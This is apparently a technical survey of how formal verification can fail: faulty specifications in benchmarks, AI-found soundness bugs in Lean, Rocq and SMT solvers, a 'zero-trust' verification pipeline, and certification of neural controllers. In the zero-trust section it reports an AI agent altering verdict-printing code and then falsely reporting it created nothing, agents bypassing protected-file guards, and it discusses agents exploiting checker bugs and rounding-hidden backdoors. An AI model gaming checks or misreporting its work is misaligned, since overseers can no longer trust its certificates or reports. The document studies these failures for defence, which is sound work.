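The audit found that CLEVER's equivalence proofs can accept a bad specification and reject a good one, even though such proofs, unlike tests, cover every input.

CLEVER's theorem has this form, where f is a program, x is an input, and P and Q are the two specifications:

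> ∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

The theorem is that a program f meets P on all inputs exactly when it meets Q on all inputs. Suppose no program can meet P on the empty list, and no program can meet Q on a one-element list. Then both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so the theorem holds even if P and Q disagree about everything else. Claude proved two equivalences that were vacuous in this way.

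Sosso and colleagues propose two remedies. The theorem could compare the specifications one input at a time, as in ∀f. ∀x. P(f, x) ↔ Q(f, x), which forces P and Q to agree wherever either can be met. Or the benchmark could require a program that satisfies each specification, which would rule out impossible ones. Neither remedy would detect a mistake that both specifications share. In three cases, an agent's specification passed because it repeated the reference's error.

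The opposite problem arises when the English description is ambiguous. The audit found 13 entries with a sound reference that no AI-written specification matched, because the agents had read the description differently. In several, the specifications differed on whether a list had to keep its original order. The hardest entry involves finding a root of a polynomial. Every AI-written specification required an exact root, but the reference accepts an approximate one, within a tolerance that the agents could not have guessed because it isn't in the description. The approximation is needed because CLEVER requires the answer to be a fraction, and x³ + 2, for example, has no fractional root.

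Over all its runs, Claude wrote a specification that the auditors considered valid for 159 of the 161 entries, but it proved equivalence to the reference for only 67. CLEVER's creators confirmed the faults in the references, but not the validity of Claude's specifications. The auditors also asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of 105 entries it had not yet matched under the improved prompt. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them, covering 11 entries, matched the reference.

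Outside a benchmark, no reference specification exists. A team could still ask two people or two models to write specifications separately, then try to prove them equivalent. If the proof fails, any input on which the specifications differ may reveal a choice that the request left open.

### Running a specification on examples

Tests can check a specification without a reference. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) has 581 tasks built from problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website. In each task, a model reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but not a program.

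Verus specifications are formulas for a solver that don't normally run. For each example, the evaluator first asks Verus to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, a tool that the researchers extended compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it. The tool can check a condition for every position in a list, but not for every integer, because that would never finish.

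A specification can fail in four ways. The researchers illustrate them with a program that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition rejects a valid input | It forbids repeated numbers, so it excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | The certificate does not cover that input |
| The precondition accepts an invalid input | It allows the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | A correct program may fail verification |
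| The postcondition rejects a correct output | It does not allow −1 | A correct program fails verification |
| The postcondition accepts a wrong output | It allows position 3 for the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | A wrong program can get a certificate |

The first and fourth faults can mislead a user, while the second and third waste time but cannot make a wrong program look right. The benchmark counts all four equally, so its failure rates overstate how often a specification would lead to a misleading certificate.

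Good test data for the second and fourth faults is scarce, because ordinary tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs. The researchers took it from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces contestants devise to break each other's programs. If Codeforces rejected a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack was valid and the attacked program gave a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. Each problem has 234 tests on average, and a specification must pass all of them.

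Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed the tests for 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's for 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's for 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored 21.5 to 25.5 per cent, but many of their specifications did not compile, so their scores partly measure knowledge of Verus. If the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent. About a quarter of its specifications that passed those tests therefore accepted something they should have rejected.

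The models could often solve the problems they specified badly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, all with a single correct answer for each input. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. This counts against the assumption that a system able to write a program can also state what the program should do.

The researchers acknowledge that finite tests can miss a fault. According to Sosso and colleagues, an earlier study that tested the 161 CLEVER reference specifications on generated inputs flagged 18, while their own audit flagged 80, which gives some idea of how much such tests can miss. The hacks are probably stronger tests than generated inputs, because people designed them to exploit particular mistakes. But they exist only for contest problems. For a banking system, someone would have to invent the wrong outputs,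 and could overlook the same case that the specification's author missed.

### Translating a specification back into English

Asking a language model whether a specification matches the request takes less work, but it misses many faulty specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 (25.7 per cent) of 191 faulty specifications that it had written for the Codeforces tasks. Amster and colleagues suggest this happens because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the formula as describing sorting, even when it doesn't.

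Their tool, claimcheck, splits the job between two models. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the request. The second compares this translation with the request and never sees the formula. In one example, the request is to remove the first element of an array, and the postcondition is:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The first model describes c as containing all the elements of a except the last. The second model then compares two plain sentences, one about the first element and one about the last, and flags the conflict.

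The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement, in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They started with correct pairs and damaged one side of some. A third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, so a model can't score well just by noticing that the formula has been edited. All 182 damaged Dafny pairs still pass verification. Each score below is the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected.

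| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the formula | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fair comparison, because claimcheck's judge has the same list. Most of claimcheck's advantage over the single model in that row comes from fewer false alarms. For safety, the share of faulty specifications caught matters more. Claimcheck caught 94.5 per cent on Dafny, compared with 92.3 for the single model, but on Lean it caught 88.4 per cent, compared with 95.9, and so missed nearly three times as many faults.

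The share of faults caught dropped by 6.0 to 8.8 points when the translating model could see the request, which supports the idea behind the tool. But a stronger judge may not need the translation. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formula scored within a point of the single model with the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on hand-labelled Lean statements, in which translating back did clearly worse than showing a model both texts.

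These scores have limited predictive value because the errors are artificial. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the faulty statements assert the opposite of the original, which is easy to notice. The Lean errors are negations, changed numbers, altered inequalities and "every" turned into "some". None of these errors resembles the missing brackets in CLEVER, which a translator would catch only by reading the formula as Lean parses it rather than as its author meant it. Translation also cannot reveal a condition that the request left out.

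### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, proposes that engineers write, review and prove properties of the specification, and treat the code as output that an AI system can regenerate and nobody needs to read. His case study is a bank transfer service. He described accounts, owners and balances in English with some mathematics, and had an AI system look for ambiguities, draft proofs and write the program. The main requirement was that a transfer never changes the total amount of money. When he added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the requirement and its proof stayed the same.

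Reviewers save a lot of work if they can read a short specification instead of a long program. The case study also shows what they can miss when they do this.

The AI system rewrote the specification in Z, a formal notation. Its version let a user move money out of someone else's account. The proof didn't reveal this, because such a transfer doesn't change the total. Farchi found the omission when he read the specification, and he added the condition that the named user must own the account.

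The corrected version has another gap, because it doesn't require the two accounts to be different. Suppose a customer with 100 transfers 30 from an account to that same account. The specification then gives the account two new balances, 70 and 130, which is impossible. The proof adds up the two accounts as separate terms, so it doesn't cover this case. A program that reads both balances first and then writes both would leave 130 in the account, 30 more than it should hold. Farchi's program checks the total before and after each transfer, which would catch the error if anyone tried such a transfer. But his list of test cases includes only transfers between different accounts.

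Farchi says that he proves properties of the specification but does not prove that the code matches it. His engineers would be relying on run-time checks to trust code they had not read. The case for reading only the specification is much stronger when a verifier such as Dafny or Verus has proved that the code meets it. Even then, the case holds only for behaviour that the specification covers. A verified withdrawal could take an hour, or copy the customer's balance to a public log, if neither the specification nor the verifier rules this out. Reviewers would also have to read every statement that the verifier accepted without proof.

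The CLEVER audit is the best evidence on whether people can get specifications right. Its references describe functions of a few lines, far simpler than a bank's software, and people still got about half of them wrong. Yet when the same people saw a specific argument against each reference, they agreed every time. Recognising an error from a concrete case seems to be much easier than spotting a missing bracket in a formula. None of these studies tested this directly, for instance by comparing reviewers who saw only formulas with reviewers who also saw examples.

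If it is right, a tool that asks for approval of `MaxCorrect` should display the predicate, search for surprising outputs that it allows, and report that it accepts 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7]. The tool could also show an English translation by a model that hasn't seen the request and list the inputs that the precondition excludes. A reviewer who knows nothing about Dafny could reject `MaxCorrect` on that evidence. The same reviewer might well approve a specification whose only fault concerns a transfer from an account to itself, unless the tool or another person tests such a transfer.

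## Searches for bugs in proof checkers and solvers

Even a perfect specification gives no protection if the checker accepts a false proof. Checkers are programs, and people have found bugs in them for decades. In 2026, AI systems became good at finding these bugs too. Developers can use these systems to repair their checkers, but an AI agent that has to deliver a proof could also find a bug and exploit it to get a false proof accepted.

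### What a proof of False does

In Lean and Rocq, False is a statement that should have no proof. If a kernel accepts a proof of False, anyone can use it to prove any other statement.

Contradictory premises affect only the code that uses them, and a reader can find them in the file. If a kernel bug lets users prove a contradiction, they can do so in any project without adding an assumption. The kernel is then unsound, so its acceptance of a proof no longer establishes the theorem.

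Most existing proofs remain valid after a bug is found in a proof checker's kernel, because they don't rely on the bug. Confirming this requires rechecking the full proof with a corrected kernel, so users who kept only the verdict can't do it. The serious risk comes from proofs built to exploit the bug, which an AI agent trained to get proofs accepted has an incentive to produce.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

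In March 2026, Stérin and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for proofs of False. They found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in independent programs that check Lean proofs. The researchers had better expert tips about where to look in Rocq, so the result doesn't show that Lean's kernel was safer.

Public vulnerability records from 2026 describe several Rocq bugs of this type, two of which concern recursion. Rocq treats a proof as a program, so a function that calls itself forever would be like a circular argument. A component called the guard checker has to confirm that every recursion ends. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72705*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the guard checker missed some recursive calls when one recursive function passed itself to another. Rocq's developers fixed this in version 9.2.0, which Rocq (2026)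 dates to March. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes another bug, still present in 9.2.0, in which the guard checker used information about a data type that an earlier step in the proof had made out of date.

Rocq has a command that lists everything a proof assumes. For the first of these bugs, the list is empty because the proof assumes nothing and exploits a missing check. The command can also miss an unsafe step. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes how a proof can rely on a consistency check being switched off and still appear to assume nothing. A separate program, coqchk, rejects the compiled file. Rocq's developers list this bug as not fixed and rate the risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* records a related bug, also unfixed, in which the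 kernel's actual settings differ from those it reports.

### Lean and the Collatz conjecture

Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel four months after the search that had found nothing there. Version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed it (Lean, 2026). Exploiting the bug requires a malicious metaprogram (code that runs while Lean builds a proof) running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug added no new danger. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend comparator, a tool that has the kernel check the exported proof separately from the code that produced it. The bug did not affect comparator.

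On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura's account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handles certain data types that contain other data types. The kernel creates an auxiliary type for them, which drops some arguments because nothing in it uses them. The kernel never checked those arguments, so a metaprogram could put an invalid expression there. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the invalid expression, but a metaprogram can bypass the front end and send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura classes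 this as an implementation error rather than a gap in Lean's logic.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it as version 4.32.2 the same day.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression hidden in the disproof. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and a fix was available. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

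### Eight fixes in a month

The developers then examined the kernel more closely. The notes for version 4.33.0, which Lean published on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator without a second checker. Most of the other changes add precautionary checks.

Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with fixes for three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

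One of these bugs, in Lean's kernel, shows how a reasonable shortcut can become unsound. A kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. Lean's test never wrongly reports that two expressions are equal, but it sometimes misses that they are. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it would report that a equals c, even if the test alone would have failed on that pair. The result was correct, but it now depended on which pairs the kernel had compared earlier. A specially built proof used this to make the kernel treat the same data type inconsistently in two places. According to the Lean project, the kernel now stores only the result for each pair it has tested.

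The second bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not determine the answer, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which disabled a later safeguard.

The third was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program, including the kernel. A counter of references to an object could overflow and corrupt memory. Exploiting this required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. An AI agent testing the zlib conversion also found a memory error in this runtime, according to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*. The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results wrong. A kernel's trusted base therefore includes the runtime and libraries it uses, which can be much larger than the kernel.

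In total, the developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August. The March search, in which one model with limited guidance found none, was therefore weak evidence that the kernel had none. This count doesn't show whether Lean is less reliable than other proof assistants, because people searched it unusually hard that summer. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

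According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, the three August bugs require deliberately constructed input. Programmers writing ordinary Lean code are very unlikely to produce such input, so the notes' warning is meant for people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

### When compiled code and logic disagree

A fourth discovery that summer looked similar but had a different cause. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem. The company found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. Lean displayed its usual signs of success, but the company stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

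Many Lean functions have both a logical definition, which theorems describe and the kernel evaluates, and a compiled version, which is machine code that should do the same thing faster. For one function that extracts part of a string, the two gave different results when the requested position was extremely large. The logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string.

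Lean's `native_decide` command lets a proof use the result of compiled code. A false proof evaluated the same expression with and without compiled code and derived that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

When a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean adds an axiom that the compiled result is correct, and the kernel checks the rest of the proof from that axiom without evaluating the compiled code. Here the axiom was false but the kernel's inferences from it were valid, so the error was in a premise, as with the contradictory axioms about bank fees.

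This also makes the problem easy to detect. Lean listed four axioms for the theorem: the three standard ones and one from `native_decide`. A benchmark such as *Vero*, which accepts only the standard three, would reject the proof even if nobody knew about the string function. The kernel bugs from July and August are harder to detect because they need no additional axiom.

Lean's list of axioms is reliable only if Lean records every use of compiled code. *soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023) showed that Lean once failed to do this. Its example ran a compiled function that depended on a random byte. If two runs gave different results, the results contradicted each other, yet Lean listed no axioms. Carneiro suggested treating compiled evaluation as an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

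Lean's developers fixed the memory error in the string function's implementation about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, and the remaining mismatch five days later. Other functions could have similar mismatches. These would not affect a proof that avoids `native_decide`, but the program it describes may still run the faulty compiled code.

### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

Dafny and Verus depend on SMT solvers, which are much larger than proof kernels and change often. These verifiers use the solver to search for values that would violate the specification. If the solver wrongly reports that such values exist, the verifier rejects a correct program, and if it wrongly reports that none exist, the verifier certifies a faulty one. The first error is easier to catch because the solver has to supply the values, which anyone can check by substituting them into the formula.

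*Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) gives an idea of how many bugs remain. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. In a six-month campaign that covered many programs, the researchers reported 20 bugs in the solver Z3, of which developers confirmed 18, and 20 in the solver cvc5, of which developers confirmed 19. These totals include crashes and other failures, so they aren't counts of soundness bugs. The paper describes one soundness bug in Z3, and it was of the less dangerous kind, where the solver reports that an impossible formula has a solution.

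TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes the dangerous kind. TBTL found it while testing its own verifier for the programs behind zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. These programs use arithmetic modulo a large prime number. TBTL reduced the problem to this equation:

> 2w₀ + w₁ = 4

The equation has many solutions, such as w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0, but cvc5 reported that it had none. The solver had a special method for numbers written in binary. If w₀ and w₁ were binary digits, each would be 0 or 1, so the left side could be at most 3 and the equation would be impossible. The solver drew this conclusion before checking that the variables were binary digits, and they were not. The fix moved six lines of code so that the check came first, and the cvc5 developers accepted it on 27 February 2026.

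At least two verifiers used this part of cvc5, and either could in principle have certified a faulty program. TBTL does not report that this happened.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites earlier work that found dozens of soundness bugs in solvers, most of them in Z3, and adds several from Philipp's own tests. Z3 wrongly reported that some formulas about finite sets had no solution, even with its default settings. Clasp, a solver for planning and configuration problems, made the same error on some inputs, and on others it reported an answer as the best possible when a better one existed. Philipp reported the Z3 and clasp bugs on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed the bugs in both reports they received, and Z3's maintainers had closed all three of theirs, two with a fix.

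A bug in one part of a solver affects only users whose formulas reach that part. Verus never generates the kind of finite-set formulas that triggered the bug in Z3, so that bug could not make Verus issue a false certificate. Users would still struggle to rule out every such bug in advance, because they rarely see the formulas and don't know which bugs remain.

### Smaller kernels and isolated checking

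One response is to keep the kernel small. The Collatz bug was in code for complicated data types, and every such feature adds rules that the kernel must implement correctly. Isabelle builds most data types outside the kernel from simpler principles, so a mistake in that code normally leads to a failed proof. But moving a feature out of the kernel makes proofs longer and slower to check, and a small kernel still depends on its compiler and runtime.

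Comparator checks proofs in isolation, so a metaprogram cannot interfere with the kernel while it runs. This was enough to protect against the bug fixed on 22 July. Isolation cannot stop a proof that exploits the kernel's own rules, because the exported proof contains the exploit. The Collatz disproof was such a proof, so users also needed a corrected kernel or another checker.

### Do independent checkers fail independently?

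The Lean project promotes a public collection of kernels written by different programmers, on the grounds that disagreements between them expose bugs. This argument has become more important as proofs have grown too long to read. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that is about 17 million lines of Lean. The article says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

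The bugs found that summer allow a small test of this claim. This table covers the Collatz bug and the three that Selsam reported:

| Bug in official Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped arguments (Collatz) | Did not share it, but an older version had another bug | Shared it |
| Grouped expressions | Rejected both false proofs | Not stated |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not share it |
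| Overflowing counter | Unaffected | Not stated |

Nanoda would have caught two of the four, and an updated version would also have caught the Collatz disproof. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, shared the Collatz bug because its code for those data types was translated from the official kernel's. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that separate checkers can share a mistake.

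The available checkers are less independent than their number suggests. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* lists one that began as a copy of nanoda. It rejects all 49 false proofs in the Arena's tests, but a checker with an undiscovered bug could do the same. The tests do stop known mistakes from returning. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, for instance, is a proof of False that a checker would accept if it compared the proof's rules with themselves instead of deriving the correct rules separately.

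Using two checkers protects less against someone searching for bugs than against randomly chosen invalid proofs, even when the checkers' bugs are unrelated. If each checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs and their errors are unrelated, together they would accept only one in a million proofs that arrive at random. Someone searching for bugs needs to find one in each checker and then write a proof that exploits both. As long as the bugs can be combined, the work of the two searches adds up rather than multiplying. The Collatz disproof shows that bugs in two checkers can be combined, and since lean4lean shared the main bug, the same disproof might have passed all three checkers.

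A second checker is still worth running. De Moura notes that the disproof needed two different bugs in two programs, and that users who rely on a second checker need current versions of both. A second checker helps most when it shares no code or runtime with the first and users install fixes promptly. The simple calculation is more accurate for accidental errors, where nobody chooses the proof to fit the bugs.

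### Rechecking a solver's answer

Users of SMT solvers can get a similar benefit if the solver writes down why a formula has no solution. Philipp illustrates such a certificate with four conditions on two statements, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of true and false satisfies all four. The certificate needs two more lines:

5. x is true. (If x were false, line 1 would make y true, and line 2 would fail.)
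6. This is a contradiction. (Line 5 makes x true, line 3 then makes y true, and line 4 fails.)

Each new line of the proof lists, in order, the earlier lines it uses, so the checker only has to follow these references. It does no searching, even if the solver searched for hours, and can be small enough to verify.

Arithmetic needs other kinds of steps. For `withdraw`, the solver must show that amount ≤ balance and balance − amount < 0 cannot both be true. The first inequality is equivalent to amount − balance ≤ 0. Adding this to the second gives 0 < 0, which is false, so the certificate only needs to record that addition.

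With such certificates, users don't have to trust the solver. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver that an AI agent wrote without any human code. It handles only one type of formula, on which it solved nearly as many problems as Z3 and cvc5. It also produces proofs for Lean to check, although these still fail on some problems. Users who accept only checked answers get no answer when a proof fails, so the failure cannot mislead them.

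Certificate checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found three widely used checkers that accepted "proofs" of contradiction for formulas that have solutions. One did not check that the last step followed from the earlier ones, another let a step cite a condition that is always true, and the third misread some numbers.

A valid certificate can also be about the wrong formula. Philipp tested Sundance, a new solver for program verification that produces proofs. Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it sometimes proved a contradiction in a different formula from the one it was given. Philipp's verified checker accepted one of these proofs because it was valid for the formula that came with it. A checker must therefore read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version, just as Necula's code consumer computes for itself what the producer has to prove.

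### Zero-trust formal methods

Philipp combined these ideas in a system whose proofs and code all come from AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5. He states what he wants and reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the code or the proofs. The system works as follows for a program that Verus has to verify:

1. A modified version of Z3 writes a certificate each time it reports that a formula has no solution.
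2. A checker generated from definitions and proofs in Isabelle examines the certificate.
3. A faster checker, written in Rust and verified with Verus, examines it again.
4. Another program recomputes the formula from Verus's intermediate code, to confirm that Z3 received the right one.

Verus relied on Z3 to verify the fast checker, which makes the third step look circular. Philipp therefore had the system certify every answer Z3 gave during that verification. The Isabelle checker doesn't depend on Verus.

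The system certified all 3,726 formulas from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a single separate checker handled the other 16, which concern fixed-width binary numbers. Certification took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus's verification. All 20 packages were Philipp's own, and three of them were the checkers, so the results don't show how much of other people's code the system could certify. The system rejects formulas it doesn't support, which limits its use but doesn't make it unsound.

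Philipp also tested whether false results could get through. He first asked AI agents to attack the system, but their safety training led them to refuse or stop, so he used a fixed list of planted faults.

| Planted fault | Attempts | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a formula that has solutions | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong translation into a formula | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
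| Hidden escape hatch | 4 | 2 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers did not fail, but most of the unverified tools around them did. For example, an agent could not edit a protected specification with the normal editing tool, but it could with an ordinary system command. In one attack, the checker rejected a proof and then printed a message that the proof was verified. An agent had made that change before the first experiment stopped, and it stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

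After repairs, the system stopped every fault on the list. This result is weaker evidence than the first round's because Philipp wrote the repairs for those same faults. The protective tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that found an unguarded way to reach them could still change them.

The clean result for translation came after many corrections. Separate AI agents reviewed the formal description of Verus's intermediate language, and four of the six reviews turned up errors, although the validation program had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, an agent found that two of the system's components split the same text into symbols differently, and used this to get a false formula certified.

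Philipp's reviewers worked separately, but nearly all used the same model, so they could share blind spots, and he doesn't claim that they are statistically independent. He cites a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson that tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Using different proof tools limits shared blind spots in the proofs, but the specifications and reviews have no comparable protection. He suggests using a second family of models for half of each pair.

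The largest remaining gap is the front end of Verus, which translates Rust into the intermediate language. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version he used that let ordinary code, with no escape hatch, "prove" a false postcondition. His system would certify the false result, because the mistake occurs during translation and Z3 then answers the translated formula correctly. His own checkers are safe from these bugs because they avoid the affected features and have a counterpart that doesn't use Verus. Other people's Rust programs have no such counterpart, so their certificates still depend on the front end being correct.

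## Certificates for learned controllers and the world models they rest on

The bugs in Verus's front end are translation errors, and certificates for learned controllers depend on two further translations. Most verifiers treat the network as if it computed exactly, though it runs in rounded computer arithmetic, and they model the controller's surroundings with equations. Experiments have shown that ignoring rounding can hide dangerous behaviour. Modelling the surroundings is the main point of dispute over proposals to certify advanced AI systems.

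### Interval bounds on one neuron

Suppose a drone has to stay out of a no-fly zone. Let d be its distance from the zone in metres, so that a negative d means the drone is inside. Once a second, a controller chooses how far to fly towards the zone. If u is the chosen move, the model of the environment is that the next distance is d′ = d − u. The controller here is a single artificial neuron:

> u = max(0, 0.5d − 1)

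A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. Here the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

To certify the controller for every distance from 0 to 10 metres, a verifier can calculate with intervals:

1. 0.5d lies in [0, 5], so 0.5d − 1 lies in [−1, 4].
2. ReLU replaces the negative values with 0, so u lies in [0, 4].
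3. The smallest possible value of d − u is 0 − 4, and the largest is 10 − 0, so d′ lies in [−4, 10].

The result includes negative distances, so the verifier cannot certify the controller. This is a false alarm, because a drone at the edge of the zone would have to move as if it were 10 metres away to reach a next distance of −4. The verifier includes this impossible case because the intervals for d and u don't record that u depends on d.

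One remedy is to split the region and repeat the calculation for each part:

| Distance d | Move u | Next distance d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 8 |

No row contains a negative distance, so these three cases prove that one step is safe. Another remedy is to keep the formula instead of the interval. When d is between 2 and 10, u equals 0.5d − 1, so d′ equals 0.5d + 1, which lies between 2 and 6.

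In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tools combine these remedies. These tools carry linear upper and lower bounds through the network and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The number of cases limits the method, because each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. A network with 100 ReLUs could in principle require 2^100 cases, though good bounds usually settle most of them early.

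### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

A controller acts many times, so every step must be safe, not only the first. In the drone example, every next distance in the table lies between 0 and 10, the same range the calculation started from. The same argument therefore applies to every later step, and the drone never enters the zone.

Reachability analysis generalises this. After each step, the verifier computes a set that contains every state the system can be in and checks that the set includes no unsafe state. Each set is slightly too large, and the verifier computes the next set from it, so after many steps the sets may include unsafe states that the real system never reaches.

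A barrier certificate avoids following the steps. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B is at most 0, it is still at most 0 after the next step.

B(d) = −d works for the drone. It is at most 0 for every starting distance from 0 to 10 and positive inside the zone. The next distance is the smaller of d and 0.5d + 1, and neither is negative when d is at least 0.

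A related method covers systems with random disturbances. Suppose a function B of the system's state is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's value at the start. If B starts at 0.01, for example, the risk is at most 1 per cent.

Engineers also use Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles. Beyond 2 metres, d − 2 halves at every step, so the drone's distance d approaches 2 metres.

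Finding such functions by hand is impractical for many complex systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes training a neural network to serve as the certificate and using a small, trusted checker to decide whether to accept it. As with proof-carrying code, the search for a certificate then doesn't have to be reliable. But checking that a network has the three properties in every state is a network-verification problem, so the checker needs sound bounds too.

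### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. For the drone, a shield could allow u only if d − u is at least 0, and otherwise substitute a move of 0. Under the model d′ = d − u, the drone then stays out of the zone whatever the network proposes. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it holds for a network of any size.

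The shield has to act while a safe action is still available. A drone that flies at 4 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If the shield waits until the drone is 1 metre from the zone, no action will keep it out. Ammann's plan includes systems in which a run-time monitor can hand control from the main controller to a backup controller. A single certificate covers the monitor and both controllers.

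A shield depends on the model as much as any other method does. If worn motors can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 4 metres per second needs 4² / (2 × 1.5), or about 5.3 metres, to stop. If it starts braking 4 metres from the zone, it will stop about 1.3 metres inside, even though the shield behaved as its designers proved it would.

### Networks that behave differently once deployed

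The certificate also has to match the network as it runs. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits. 32-bit arithmetic can't represent 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, and 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0. 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct result, 1. The order of operations also matters, because 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in both.

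Researchers first exploited this against claims of robustness. An image classifier is robust around an image if it gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that broke such claims for a network that a verifier had certified. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong answers. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors in the optimisation software inside some verifiers to hide a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition.

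More careful arithmetic inside the verifier would prevent Zombori's attack, but not the one in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). That attack uses the difference between the exact network and the deployed one, so it can work even when the verifier's result is entirely correct for the exact network.

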